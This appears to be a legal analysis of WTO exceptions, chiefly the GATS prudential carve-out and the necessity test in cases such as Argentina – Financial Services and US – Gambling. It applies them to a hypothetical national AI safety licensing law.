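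The word "reasonable" would allow a panel to weigh a rule's burdens against its benefits. Under the sample law, the complaining state would ask why a 90-day wait was reasonable when Anthropic thought 14 days enough for itself. The final carve-out omits the word, as it omits "necessary". Even so, the panel in *Argentina – Financial Services* required a rational connection between the measure and its prudential aim. Drafters who want a light test like this would do better to write it into the treaty than to leave it to a panel.

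Dropping the ban on arbitrary discrimination helps a state whose rules fall mainly on foreigners, as the sample law does. The four countries' 1991 version would have been especially hard on such a state because it also covered arbitrary restrictions, so it could have caught a threshold that treated every firm identically. But trading partners want some protection against abuse, and the sentence that replaced that ban is now the most disputed part of the clause. Public Citizen thinks it cancels the exception, while most governments that have commented treat it as a guard against abuse. Drafters of an AI exception might get more certainty from a narrow ban on discrimination by nationality than from a vague ban on avoiding treaty commitments, even though the narrow ban looks stricter.

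Under the SEACEN proposal to keep prudential measures out of dispute settlement, the sample law's regulator could have refused a licence for lack of evidence without having to defend the decision in a trade dispute. A regulator that wanted to protect local firms could have done the same, so trading partners had reason to worry. The same SEACEN paper also argued that countries needed a core of strong domestic financial institutions. States with few AI developers will face similar suspicions. They are unlikely to win complete immunity from review, but they could reasonably ask for panels with technical expertise, as the financial regulators did.

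Negotiators also chose not to define prudential measures precisely. USTR argues that the open list was wise because the 2008 financial crisis showed how quickly risks in the financial sector can change. The same argument applies at least as strongly to AI. But a vague term was easier for financial regulators to work with. The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from the leading economies meet, had published common capital standards in 1988, so some rules were plainly prudential. AI regulators have nothing as settled to point to. If an AI carve-out referred only to "safety reasons", a panel would have little beyond the dictionary meaning to interpret it, so the carve-out probably needs a short definition as well as an open list of examples.

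### Scheduling and the refusal to define "prudential"

Once the GATS was in force, its members had to decide whether to list their prudential rules in their schedules. In 2001 the WTO's Council for Trade in Services adopted guidelines under which a measure taken in accordance with paragraph 2(a) "constitutes an exception to the agreement and should not be scheduled". The trade news service SUNS (1995) had already observed, in a June report on Japan's financial commitments, that prudential regulations did not need to be listed.

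The guideline spared governments from listing every banking rule, but a state that left a measure off its list risked a panel finding that it was not prudential. According to Key, countries that doubted whether others would accept a measure listed it as a limitation anyway. Governments that opened their computer services sectors in the 1990s can no longer add such a limitation for AI licensing without offering compensation.

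Most regulators seemed content with the uncertainty. Key suggested in the 1999 article that governments, the only parties that can bring WTO cases, might prefer to respect each other's judgement about what is prudential. Wallach and Tucker thought this confidence was misplaced, pointing out in 2010 that Panama, whose economy depends on offshore finance, was threatening to sue countries that listed it as a tax haven. Panama brought its case against Argentina two years later. AI regulators can expect even less restraint, since the United States already presses its partners to drop rules that burden American technology companies.

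Some governments wanted a clearer clause. In the services talks that began in 2000, Switzerland complained that prudential rules could be disproportionate and limit the role of foreign institutions. It suggested using the standards of the Basel Committee and similar bodies to define which measures the carve-out protects. According to Cornford, developed countries appeared to favour a tighter definition, while many developing countries preferred to keep the clause broad, partly because they had little say in writing the standards. Key says that financial regulators resisted attempts to define its limits more clearly. USTR reports that WTO members discussed the clause's scope in December 2001 and chose not to limit it.

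The drafters may have been lucky not to limit the carve-out to measures that followed international standards. The Basel Committee's next set of standards, Basel II, came out in 2004 and let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. Under such a limit, a government that wanted stricter rules after the 2008 crash would have had a weaker defence. Tying an AI carve-out to international standards carries the same risk, particularly if the early standards rely on developers' own evaluations.

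### Attempts at clarification after 2008

The financial crisis revived the argument, this time from people who thought the clause was too weak. In September 2009 a United Nations commission of experts, chaired by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, warned that the GATS and similar agreements might stop governments from changing their financial rules, and called for a review. *The WTO's Financial Services Terms and Deregulation*, a brief for the G-24 group of developing countries, raised concerns about how market access commitments could affect bans on risky services and limits on the size of banks.

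In March 2010, Senator Ron Wyden asked USTR whether it would propose changes to the WTO's rules. USTR replied that the rules already protected American regulators and that it saw no need for changes. Business groups also opposed loosening the wording. In 2009, during a review of the similar clause in American investment treaties, the Emergency Committee for American Trade had told the State Department that more flexibility would expose American investors abroad to discrimination.

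Wallach and Tucker proposed a new text that adds consumers to the list of people protected and drops the anti-avoidance sentence. The exception would apply unless the complaining state could show that the measure is not intended to protect those people or the stability of the financial system. The regulator would therefore win if the evidence were evenly balanced, and a complaining state would find it very difficult to prove what another government did not intend. This makes the text attractive to regulators, but exporting countries seem unlikely to accept it.

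In May 2012 two members of Congress, Sander Levin and Barney Frank, wrote to Geithner, by then Treasury Secretary, about the similar clauses in American trade and investment agreements. They feared that the clauses covered the soundness of individual firms but not risks to the whole system, and that the anti-avoidance sentence undid the exception. According to Barbee and Lester's *Financial Services in the TTIP* (2014), Geithner answered that the agreements gave regulators enough flexibility and that the footnote on "prudential reasons" only added examples. His reading of the footnote would help Malaysia a little if it ever argued for an open list under its 2025 deal. Barbee and Lester think the critics overstated the danger, but they still recommend clearer wording in future agreements because it would have little downside and might reassure people.

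The GATS text has not changed. A three-quarters majority of WTO members can adopt a binding interpretation without amending the text, but members have never done so for this clause. When the clause first reached a panel, the United States suggested that the panel decide the case without interpreting the clause if possible.

### How much the drafting history counts

WTO panels follow the rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Article 31 requires them to interpret a treaty by the ordinary meaning of its words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. They must also take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning, and of later practice that shows such an agreement. Under Article 32, drafting history is a supplementary means of interpretation. A panel may use it to confirm the meaning it has already reached, or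 to settle the meaning if the text remains ambiguous or leads to an absurd or unreasonable result. The drafts therefore do not bind a panel, and a clear text prevails over them.

USTR used the rejected drafts in roughly this way in 2014. It argued from the words of paragraph 2(a) that a state need not show that its measure is necessary, and cited the drafts in support. They add little on this point, because the word "necessary" is plainly missing, but they matter more for the anti-avoidance sentence, whose meaning is much less clear. USTR argued that a panel should not read a ban on arbitrary discrimination into that sentence, because members had considered one and rejected it.

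This is a fairly good argument, and the timing makes it stronger than USTR's version. USTR described the discrimination test as an idea from early in the negotiations, but the four countries were still proposing it in October 1991, about two months before Dunkel issued his draft. The negotiators are therefore unlikely to have forgotten it.

It is less clear what the negotiators meant by leaving out the test. They may have rejected the idea, or thought that the new anti-avoidance sentence did the same job in fewer words. The European Union, whose 1990 draft contained the test, told the panel in 2014 that the sentence had a rationale comparable to the chapeau's. The United States cited that draft to argue the opposite. USTR quotes no negotiator explaining the change, and the last talks were informal. Many current members, including China and Russia, joined the WTO later and had no part in the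 choice.

Differences in wording between WTO agreements are also weaker evidence of the drafters' intent than lawyers sometimes assume. Raghavan recounts that officials checking the legal texts after December 1993 noticed that the agreements used different language on the same issues, but left much of it unchanged for fear of upsetting the overall bargain. Given the drafts, the difference in wording between the carve-out and the chapeau was probably deliberate, but a panel would need to see the drafts to know that.

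The scheduling guideline has a similar weakness as evidence that members regard the carve-out as broad, which is how USTR used it. Although it looks like the kind of later agreement that Article 31 covers, the WTO's appeal judges held in *US – Gambling* that the 2001 guidelines were not subsequent practice, because members had adopted them as non-binding help for future negotiations. In *Argentina – Financial Services* the appeal judges concluded from the text, context and purpose of paragraph 2(a) that it does not restrict the types of measure it can cover.

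Negotiators of an AI exception should therefore not count on a panel to notice what they deleted. If they decide against a necessity test, they can say so in a footnote or in a joint statement that all the parties accept when they conclude the treaty. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires a panel to consider both. Agreeing on either would be harder than deleting a word, because the parties would have to find out whether they all meant the same thing by the deletion.

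## Argentina – Financial Services: which measures count as prudential

The prudential carve-out went untested for almost two decades, until Argentina relied on it in a dispute with Panama. Delimatsis and Hoekman call the case "rather distinctive" in *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS*, and it was an odd first test, since it concerned tax havens more than the safety of banks. But the panel had to decide what a "prudential reason" is and how closely a measure must serve one. A panel applying an AI safety carve-out would face the same two questions.

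### Argentina's list and the eight measures

Argentina wanted to stop its residents from hiding income in countries that keep financial information secret. A decree of May 2013 divided other countries into "cooperative" and "non-cooperative" ones. A country could become cooperative by signing an agreement to exchange tax information and then exchanging it. But Argentina could also treat a country as cooperative if it had only begun negotiating such an agreement.

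*Argentina* (2016), the report of the WTO's Appellate Body (its appeal judges), lists eight measures that applied to business with non-cooperative countries. The table's last column gives the main exception Argentina pleaded for each.

| Measure | Effect on business with non-cooperative countries | Exception pleaded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taxed interest paid to lenders there as if all of it were profit | Enforcing domestic laws, GATS Article XIV(c) |
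| 2 | Presumed that money arriving from there was unjustified wealth unless the taxpayer proved otherwise | Article XIV(c) |
| 3 | Applied special valuation rules to transactions, for tax purposes | Article XIV(c) |
| 4 | Counted expenses only in the tax year of actual payment | Article XIV(c) |
| 5 | Set extra conditions for selling reinsurance in Argentina | Prudential carve-out |
| 6 | Set extra conditions for stockbrokers carrying out orders from there | Prudential carve-out |
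| 7 | Set extra requirements for registering a branch | Article XIV(c) |
| 8 | Required central bank authorisation to buy foreign currency | Article XIV(c) |

Some of these measures made a large difference. According to Panama's account of the first measure, in an addendum to the panel report, the WTO's *Argentina* (2015), Argentina taxed a lender's presumed profit at 35%. It presumed that a bank in a cooperative country made a profit of 43% on the interest it received, so the bank paid 15.05% of the interest in tax. For a lender in a non-cooperative country it presumed a profit of 100%, so the tax was 35% of the interest. Panama claimed that Argentina's measures affected 71 WTO members, including 32 of the 34 least developed countries.

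The two measures for which Argentina pleaded the carve-out look more like financial regulation. To operate through a branch in Argentina, a foreign reinsurer (a company that insures insurance companies against their own losses) had to show either that its parent company was incorporated in a cooperative country or that a supervisor with an information-sharing arrangement with Argentina oversaw the parent. Argentina argued that its measures prevented money laundering and protected investors and the soundness of its financial system, according to the law firm White & Case's *WTO Appellate Body Report* (2016). The concern is reasonable, because a reinsurer that nobody can inspect may be unable to pay when an insurer needs it.

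Panama asked for consultations on 12 December 2012, and the WTO set up a panel on 25 June 2013, according to USTR. Argentina listed Panama as non-cooperative when Panama complained. It later reclassified Panama as cooperative, although Panama had no information agreement with Argentina and, as White & Case notes, was not negotiating one. The panel reported in September 2015 and found that all eight measures breached most-favoured-nation treatment, so Argentina had to rely on exceptions to defend them.

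### A broad reading of "prudential reasons"

As Martin and Mercurio (2018) explain in *Towards a Convergence of Trade and Investment Law*, the panel distinguished "prudential measures" from "measures taken for prudential reasons". The clause uses the second phrase, so only the reason has to be prudential. A state does not have to show that its rule belongs to a recognised type, such as a capital requirement. This mattered for Argentina because few banking supervisors would have listed a tax-information test among their usual tools.

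The panel then used a dictionary to define "prudential" as "preventive or precautionary". It treated the aims named in paragraph 2(a), such as protecting depositors, as examples, so states could rely on others. It also accepted that the meaning changes over time, because financial regulation reflects what governments know and value. The panel said states should have enough freedom to define their own prudential reasons, and each may decide how much protection it wants. It took this last point from earlier rulings on the general exceptions, where WTO judges have long said the same about health and public morals.

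Panama argued that prudential measures should be temporary. The panel disagreed and allowed measures to stay in place for as long as the circumstances that justified them continue, even permanently. The danger also did not have to be imminent. The panel observed that problems in a financial system can build up unseen and then break out quickly, so a government that waits for clear signs of a crisis may act too late.

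This part of the ruling is very favourable to AI regulators. Harm from a dangerous model might also come suddenly and with little warning, so a permanent licensing law covering models that have not yet hurt anyone would fit easily within the panel's idea of a preventive measure. Argentina passed this stage too, because the panel accepted that its reasons were prudential.

### Why Argentina lost

The panel interpreted the word "for" in "for prudential reasons" to mean that a measure must have a prudential cause, which implies "a rational relationship of cause and effect" between the measure and the reason. The defending state has to demonstrate this relationship from the measure's "design, structure or architecture". The central issue is whether the measure is adequate, meaning that its design contributes to the result the state wants. The panel said this would depend on the facts of each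 case.

Argentina's defence failed because its list of countries did not reflect which governments gave it tax information. Argentina argued that a lack of this information made dealings with some countries risky. But a reinsurer from a country that had only opened negotiations escaped the extra conditions, although its government gave Argentina no more information than a non-cooperative government did. Panama was the clearest example. *The prudential carve out*, an analysis by the South African trade law centre tralac, makes the same point, that access to information would have had a rational link to Argentina's aims but the measures did not deliver it.

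The European Union told the panel that it doubted whether Argentina applied objective criteria, since a country could qualify as cooperative merely by agreeing to start talks, and other countries still classed as non-cooperative might have been equally ready to talk.

Argentina had a reason for the lenient treatment, which Martin and Mercurio describe as encouraging Panama to conclude a tax agreement quickly. Offering a reward in advance is ordinary diplomacy and might have produced more information in the long run. But the panel judged the measures by what they did about the risk at the time.

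A post on a trade law blog, *WTO Panel Report on Argentine “Sanctions” Against Panama Tax Haven*, points out that the outcome was strange. Panama won because Argentina had treated it better than other members, such as Hong Kong, which had the real grievance. The panel ruled that any WTO member may complain about most-favoured-nation treatment even if it is not the victim. A state with an AI licensing law could therefore face a complaint from a country whose developers the law favours, or from one with no developers at all.

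Tucker, who had earlier co-written Public Citizen's critique of the carve-out, argues in *WTaxO Lesson #1* (2015) that the test can be stricter than the ordinary exceptions, which require a measure to be "necessary". In his reading, the panel did not ask how much of its goal Argentina had achieved, and any inconsistency was enough for the scheme to fail.

The rest of the panel's ruling gives him some support. The other six measures used the same list, and the panel found them necessary for enforcing Argentina's laws. They failed only under the chapeau, because the panel held that the list led to arbitrary and unjustifiable discrimination. The panel therefore accepted that a measure with this flaw could be "necessary", but not that it could be "for" a prudential reason. It seems to have read a consistency requirement into the first sentence of the carve-out, though the text does not obviously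 contain one.

But Tucker probably overstates how fragile the defence is. The flaw in Argentina's scheme was in the distinction that caused the breach, between countries it treated better and countries it treated worse. The panel might not have struck down a scheme with a minor anomaly elsewhere. Argentina could also have fixed the flaw easily by keeping both measures and applying them to every country that did not share information, including Panama. That would have left Panama worse off, even though it won the case. A state that loses as Argentina did may only have to close a loophole, whereas one that fails a necessity test may have to replace its rule with a milder one.

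### The American objection

The United States, a third party in the dispute, had urged the panel to adopt a lighter test. According to USTR, the word "for" neither requires nor permits an assessment of how far a measure achieves its aim. The carve-out omits not only "necessary" but also "relating to", a phrase in the conservation exception in the agreement on goods that WTO judges have interpreted as requiring means reasonably related to the end. USTR concluded that a state need only identify the prudential reason for which it acted, leaving abuse to the anti-avoidance sentence. Brazil likewise told the panel that the carve-out requires no proof of necessity or proportionality and that the anti-avoidance sentence is its only limit.

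The comparison of wording is a strong argument against a necessity test but a weaker one against the test the panel adopted, because "for" has to mean something. USTR itself insisted that an interpreter must give meaning to every term. If a state only had to name a reason, a sentence in the law's preamble would be enough. A rule whose design cannot help achieve its stated aim is also evidence that the state had some other aim.

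This kind of evidence is not conclusive, though, and here the American objection has some force. A state that leaves an obvious gap in a rule may be lying about its purpose, but it is more likely to have been careless. A sincere but badly designed rule qualifies if "for" refers only to the state's purpose, but not under the panel's reading, because the panel also asked whether the measure was fit to contribute to its aim. Financial supervisors have a fairly good idea of what works, but AI regulators know much less. They are therefore more likely to adopt a rule in good faith that turns out to be useless, so the choice between the two readings matters more to them.

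In most cases, however, the two readings would give the same result. They diverge only where the design of a rule undercuts its stated aim, as with Argentina's list. The panel asked whether Argentina's measures contributed to their aim, not how much. The appeal judges later stressed that the word "necessary" requires a panel to assess both the extent of the contribution and how far the measure restricts trade. A rule that restricts trade heavily and contributes only a little to its aim would therefore pass both the American test and the panel's, but might fail a necessity test.

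On balance, the panel's reading of "for" without any qualifying words seems better. Under the American reading, only the anti-avoidance sentence would prevent abuse, and no panel has applied that sentence. But the question is close enough that negotiators who want the American reading should not rely on "for" alone to secure it.

### What the appeal decided

Both sides appealed, and in April 2016 the Appellate Body overturned the finding of breach on all eight measures. The panel had presumed that services from cooperative and non-cooperative countries were "like" without examining whether they competed. The Appellate Body held that a panel can presume this only when a measure distinguishes between services exclusively by origin. Argentina's list also depended on each country's rules about tax information, so the panel should have examined the competition between the services. The Appellate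 Body did not do so itself and took no view on whether the services were like. Since no breach remained, it made no recommendation, and Argentina did not have to change anything, even though it had lost on every exception the panel decided.

The Appellate Body also held that the panel was wrong to consider Argentina's access to tax information when deciding whether it treated foreign services less favourably. The test is whether a measure shifts the conditions of competition against the foreign service, and a good regulatory reason for the shift belongs under an exception. The state with the sample licensing law therefore cannot argue that its stricter treatment of the most capable models is not less favourable because those models are riskier. If the models compete and the law shifts competition against the foreign ones, the state has to justify it by the risk under an exception, so the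 exception's wording matters more.

Panama appealed only one point about the carve-out. It argued that because paragraph 2 is headed "Domestic Regulation", the clause covers only rules of that kind, such as licensing standards, and not limits on market access. The judges rejected this because the clause applies "notwithstanding any other provisions of the Agreement", so it can excuse a breach of any duty in the GATS, including most-favoured-nation treatment, national treatment and market access. They held that the heading does not limit this wording, and also pointed to the GATS preamble, which recognises the right of members to regulate in pursuit of national policy objectives.

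If the judges had agreed with Panama, a similar AI clause could have excused a safety test but not a ban. The state would have had no defence under the clause in the most serious cases, where it concludes that nobody should release a certain kind of model. Under the ruling, a ban that works as a quota of zero can at least be eligible for the exception.

Nobody appealed the panel's interpretation of "prudential reasons" and "for", or its conclusion that measures 5 and 6 failed the test. The panel did not rule on the anti-avoidance sentence because Argentina had already lost. White & Case calls the meaning of "prudential reasons" the more critical issue and expects it to wait for a future dispute. The Appellate Body has neither approved nor rejected the rational-relationship test, and the finding of breach that made the test necessary no longer stands. Later panels are not strictly bound by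 this reasoning, but one facing the question again would very likely start from it.

### The test applied to the sample licensing law

The existing carve-out covers only measures that affect the supply of financial services, so it would rarely help an AI regulator. A state might invoke it to regulate a model that could break into banks' networks, because financial stability is a listed aim. But the sample law mainly affects AI services, and a panel would probably want a closer connection to finance. It is more useful to suppose that a treaty excused measures taken "for AI safety reasons" and that a panel interpreted those words the way the 2015 panel interpreted paragraph 2(a).

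Most of the sample law would then have a good chance of counting as prudential. Testing models before release has an obvious link to keeping dangerous ones off the market, and a capability threshold directs the tests at models that are likely to be dangerous. The regulator's power to refuse a licence while evidence is incomplete also qualifies in principle, because the panel accepted preventive action against risks that are not imminent.

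The 90-day wait is harder to defend because the law does not require anyone to do anything during it. The state would have to explain how delay alone makes the next model safer, perhaps because users find faults during the wait that the successor would otherwise inherit. It would have a stronger case if the wait ended when the evaluators had reported on the model. A developer can also avoid the wait by not selling in the country, in which case the rule delays nothing. A panel might accept that the rule contributes only partly to safety, but the state should expect to be asked about this. Anthropic's choice of a shorter wait would matter less here, since a rule can pass this test even if a milder one would have done as well.

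Exemptions are a greater threat to the state's defence. Suppose the state exempts its one promising local developer to give the firm time to grow, even though its model scores above the threshold. The local model is as capable as the foreign ones that need a licence, so the exemption doesn't follow the risk. The state could then lose its defence for the whole licensing requirement, even though the tests still do some good. Exempting all models below the threshold causes no such problem, as long as the threshold marks a real difference in danger.

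Some exemptions with better motives would fail too. A regulator would almost exactly repeat Argentina's mistake if it treated a country's developers as already tested once that country's government opened talks on mutual recognition of safety tests. The same is true of a provisional licence for any company that promises to submit to evaluation later. The regulator could avoid the problem by asking for something that lowers the risk immediately, such as a limit on the number of users or access for evaluators from the first day.

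Other inconsistencies would be easier to defend:

- If the law covers only new models, equally capable older ones stay on the market untested. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the state can reply that a licence would come too late. It has no such answer for a model that runs on its developer's own servers.
- If ministries may use models that the public may not, the complaining state will ask why a dangerous model is safe in a government office. Fewer users and closer supervision might be a sufficient answer, depending on the danger.
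- If universities are exempt, the state could say that they do not offer their models to the public. The answer fails as soon as one of them does.

The fifth provision needs particular care because it leaves so much to judgement. Refusing a foreign model for thin evidence looks rational, but not if the regulator then licenses a local one on evidence just as thin. The wording of the law will not protect the regulator in that case. It should apply a written standard for how much evidence is enough and record its decisions on every application, including those from local firms. The defending state has to demonstrate the link, and these records may be its best proof.

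### Whether "AI safety reasons" has a settled meaning

"Prudential" had common banking standards behind it, and governments kept repeating the word in treaties. Martin and Mercurio examined 27 trade and investment agreements from 2014 and 2015. Of these, 17 allow measures "for prudential reasons" and two more incorporate the GATS annex. "AI safety" has nothing comparable. Some people use it to talk about models that could help to build weapons or escape human control, and others to talk about chatbots that harm teenagers or software that discriminates against job applicants.

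The vagueness of "safety" probably matters less before a panel than one might expect. The 2015 panel interpreted "prudential" using a dictionary, the examples in the clause and the state's freedom to choose its own aims, rather than the practice of supervisors. A panel that treated "safety" the same way would accept measures against almost any physical danger from AI, and perhaps against many other risks. A state that could name a specific danger should not lose because the term is vague.

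The lack of a tradition is a bigger problem when the state has to show that its measure contributes to the aim. Nobody seriously disputes that a bank with more capital can absorb larger losses, but there is no similar agreement that passing a particular test shows a model is safe. Testing models is starting to become standard, but waiting periods are much further from it.

A state could also draw an analogy to medicines regulation. Regulators routinely refuse to license a drug until its maker has supplied enough evidence that it is safe, which is close to what the sample law's fifth provision does. The analogy helps because trading partners already accept this practice. It would only partly persuade a panel, though, because drug regulators know what a good clinical trial looks like, while there is not yet a comparable understanding of what makes a good AI evaluation.

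Trading partners are likely to be harder to persuade. If each state may define AI safety for itself, an exporting country has little idea which measures it is agreeing to excuse. Canada and the EU dealt with a milder form of this problem in their trade agreement by adding principles to the prudential exception. Each side may choose its own level of protection, including one above common international standards. When a measure is challenged, the urgency of the situation and the information available at the time both count. Similar principles for AI could partly substitute for a regulatory tradition. But Canada and the EU had long experience of supervising banks when they wrote theirs, and states that have only just begun to regulate AI may find it difficult to agree even on principles.

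## The necessity test

A state without a special treaty clause for AI would have to defend its safety law under the general exceptions, which are harder to satisfy than the prudential carve-out. Most of the general exceptions an AI regulator could use cover only "necessary" measures. In WTO disputes, a measure is necessary if the state had no reasonably available alternative that would restrict trade less and protect people just as well. Some treaties have added the word "necessary" to their prudential carve-outs.

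For services, GATS Article XIV provides exceptions for public morals and public order in paragraph (a) and for life and health in paragraph (b). A footnote limits the public order exception to genuine and sufficiently serious threats to a fundamental interest of society. A law against models that help people make weapons could fit either paragraph. Tucker argues in *WTaxO Lesson #4* that states should plead every plausible exception for every measure, which Argentina did not do. So the state with the sample licensing law should probably plead both.

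### "Necessary", "relating to" and "for"

Treaties use different words for how closely a measure must serve its aim. The general exceptions for goods in Article XX of the GATT excuse measures "relating to" the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. In *Korea – Beef* (2000), the WTO's appeal judges called this wording more flexible than "necessary". They cited their earlier findings that an American clean-air rule had a "substantial relationship" to conservation and that an American ban on certain shrimp imports was "reasonably related" to protecting sea turtles. The GATS has no such conservation exception, so a services regulator cannot use the looser wording unless a new treaty supplies it.

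| Wording | Link the state must show | Effect of a milder alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "Necessary" | Closer to indispensable than to merely helpful | Defeats the defence if it is reasonably available and protects as well |
| "Relating to" | A close and genuine relationship of ends and means | Not part of the test |
| "For prudential reasons", as the 2015 panel read it | A rational relationship of cause and effect | Not part of the test |

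Under the necessity test, a sincere and useful rule can therefore fail because the complaining state has thought of a gentler one.

### *Korea – Beef* and the weighing of factors

From 1990, South Korea made small shops choose between selling domestic and imported beef, while supermarkets had to sell the two in separate areas. Most small shops chose domestic beef, and by 1998 about 45,000 shops sold it, while about 5,000 sold imported beef. Korea said the separation stopped butchers from passing off cheaper foreign beef as Korean, and invoked the exception for measures necessary to enforce domestic laws.

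The appeal judges described "necessary" as a point on a scale from "making a contribution to" an aim to being "indispensable" to it, and put it much nearer to "indispensable". If a measure is not indispensable, a panel weighs the importance of the aim, the measure's contribution to it and the effect on trade. The more vital the aim, the more readily a panel should accept the measure as necessary.

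Korea lost mainly because it fought the same fraud in pork, seafood and restaurants with inspections, record-keeping and fines. It replied that investigations catch fraud only after it happens, whereas separate shops prevent it. The judges accepted that the shops helped prevent fraud, but thought Korea could have achieved the same result by spending more on ordinary enforcement. They also objected that Korea had moved most of the cost of enforcement from its own budget to importers. A licensing law that makes mostly foreign developers pay for tests is open to the same objection, although many countries make drug and aircraft manufacturers pay for theirs.

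### The steps and the burden of proof

In *US – Gambling* (2005), the WTO's appeal judges set out the order in which a panel should proceed:

1. It assesses how important the aim is.
2. It assesses how much the measure contributes to the aim.
3. It assesses how much the measure restricts trade.
4. It compares the measure with any less restrictive alternatives, in the light of the aim's importance.

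The defending state must first produce enough evidence on these factors to show that its measure is necessary. It does not have to rule out every milder measure, which the judges called an impracticable and often impossible burden. The complaining state must propose any alternative, and the defending state must then show that it is not reasonably available. It can argue that the alternative is merely theoretical, that it would cost too much or be too difficult technically, or that it would not provide the level of protection the state has chosen. The test is objective, so a panel will consider what the government says about its own law but does not have to accept it.

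*United States Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, a commentary on the case written for an American Law Institute project, describes an apparent contradiction in the necessity test. If a panel really weighs a law's benefits against its effects on trade, it can reject a law that improves safety too little to justify the restriction. But if a state may choose its own level of protection and every alternative must match it, the panel has little left to balance. The 2005 ruling is closer to the second view, because the judges said that once the state has shown that the proposed alternative is not reasonably available, it follows that the measure is necessary. This helps a safety rule that restricts trade heavily, as long as no less restrictive alternative protects as well.

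### *US – Gambling*

The dispute began in 2003, when Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean state with an online betting industry, complained about American laws that stopped its companies from taking bets from the United States. The appeal dealt with three federal statutes, including the Wire Act, that ban many kinds of betting across state or national borders. The United States denied having made any commitment on gambling, but the judges held that the full commitment in its GATS schedule on "other recreational services (except sporting)" included betting. *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl, 2009) treats the case as an example of how market access commitments can have unexpected consequences.

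The United States then argued that Article XVI forbids only limits "in the form of numerical quotas", and that its laws contained no numbers. The judges replied that zero is a quantity. The lower panel had pointed out that, on the US reading, a law stating "all foreign services are prohibited" would escape the article because it mentions no number. The ban therefore breached the market access rule, and Antigua did not have to show that the ban treated foreigners worse than Americans.

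The United States defended its laws on grounds of public morals and public order. The panel accepted that these aims were "vital and important in the highest degree" and that the laws served them. It examined each danger separately and found some evidence for money laundering, fraud, compulsive gambling and underage gambling, but no concrete evidence that online betting was especially vulnerable to organised crime. It also accepted that remote betting had its own risks because it is fast, anonymous and easy for new firms to enter. But it rejected the defence because the United States had refused Antigua's invitation to negotiate a solution that might have made the ban unnecessary.

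The appeal judges reversed the panel's finding because negotiations have an uncertain outcome and so cannot be compared with an existing law. Antigua had proposed no other alternative, and the judges saw no reason for the panel to look for one itself. The ban therefore passed the necessity test. Weak pleading by Antigua, which complained that it had not had a proper opportunity to answer the defence, may partly explain this result. A larger complainant with more lawyers would probably propose several alternatives.

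Other parts of the reasoning would help an AI regulator more reliably. The judges did not require evidence specific to Antiguan companies, because the United States was concerned about remote betting wherever it came from. A state could likewise defend a rule about highly capable models without showing that foreign ones are more dangerous. It could also regulate AI more strictly than ordinary software if it had evidence of risks specific to AI.

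The defence still failed, because the United States also had to satisfy the chapeau. The text of another federal law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take bets on horse races by telephone or online. The United States answered that this civil statute could not implicitly repeal criminal ones, but the panel was not persuaded, and the appeal judges let its finding stand. They held only that the United States had failed to prove that its ban applied equally to foreign and domestic bookmakers, and did not decide whether the Act exempted American firms.

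The judges rejected Antigua's other evidence of discrimination, that prosecutors had left some American betting sites alone, because a handful of cases proved little without knowing how many suppliers there were and why prosecutors had not acted. The United States therefore failed on one narrow point. It could presumably have fixed the problem by banning online bets on horses as well, or by letting Antiguan firms take them.

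The United States did not fix the problem, and it lost again on the chapeau in follow-up proceedings about whether it had complied. Antigua put its annual loss at $3.4 billion and the United States put it at $500,000, according to InformationWeek's *Antigua Wins Another Round In Online Gambling Fight With U.S*. In December 2007 an arbitrator set it at $21 million and allowed Antigua to seek permission to suspend American intellectual property rights up to that value each year. Antigua did so in January 2013, as Intellectual Property Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014) recounts. The dispute was still unsettled in 2017, when Antigua was claiming about $200 million and said the United States had offered about $2 million, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *US Misrepresentations Called Antigua Online Gambling Case* (2017).

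### How often the general exceptions succeed

Public Citizen has counted how often states win with these defences. Rangel (2022), in *WTO General Exceptions*, found that 2 of 48 attempts between 1995 and 2021 succeeded. The attempts failed at different stages:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Attempts that failed there |
|---|---|---|
| Panel agrees to consider the exception | 48 | 8 |
| Measure serves an aim that the exception covers | 40 | 9 |
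| Measure is "necessary" or "relating to" the aim | 31 | 17 |
| Chapeau | 14 | 12 |

The wording of the exception seems to matter. By Rangel's figures, 61% of attempts to use an exception failed where the state had to show that its measure was necessary, compared with 37.5% where it had to show only that the measure related to the aim.

Rangel's count is broadly sound, but it treats each exception a panel analysed as a separate attempt, so a dispute in which a state pleaded three exceptions can count three times. *US – Gambling* appears twice, for the original case and the follow-up. Rangel's footnotes list about 33 separate disputes, and the state eventually won two of them, so the success rate is about 6% per dispute rather than 4% per attempt. The eight attempts that panels declined to consider are also weak evidence about the exceptions, because panels decided most of those cases under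 separate WTO agreements on food safety or technical standards.

One of Rangel's simplifications, by contrast, lowers the failure rate. In a dispute over Indonesia's import licences, the panel ruled on the chapeau without first applying the necessity test, and Rangel assumed that all three of Indonesia's defences had passed that test. Without those three, the failure rate for necessity rises from 61% to 70%.

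The most important omission is *EC – Asbestos*. The appeal judges agreed that France's ban on asbestos was justified on health grounds, but they also found no breach, so France did not need the exception. Although Rangel's stated rule excludes the case, it is probably the closest precedent for a ban on a dangerous AI model, and the judges ruled in France's favour.

Even with these corrections, the success rate is low, and others agree. METI, Japan's trade ministry, tells Japanese companies that most such defences have failed and that a foreign trade restriction defended on policy grounds probably breaks WTO rules. Public Citizen's previous count, *Only One of 44 Attempts to Use the GATT Article XX* (2015), also found a low success rate. A letter from members of Congress, published by Rep. Jayapal's office, cites the newer count as a reason to rewrite the USMCA's data rules, whose exception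 uses the same language.

The low success rate does not clearly show that the exceptions are useless for genuine safety laws. Many of the losing measures look like protection for local industry, including Korea's rules for beef shops, China's limits on rare earth exports, India's requirement that solar developers buy Indian cells, and American tariffs on Chinese goods. Governments also choose which laws to challenge, and presumably pick the ones they expect to beat. By Public Citizen's own figures, defending states lose about 91% of all WTO cases that reach a final ruling, so a 96% failure rate for these defences is not far from the norm. Public Citizen takes both numbers as signs of a biased system, but they could also arise because governments settle or drop weak complaints.

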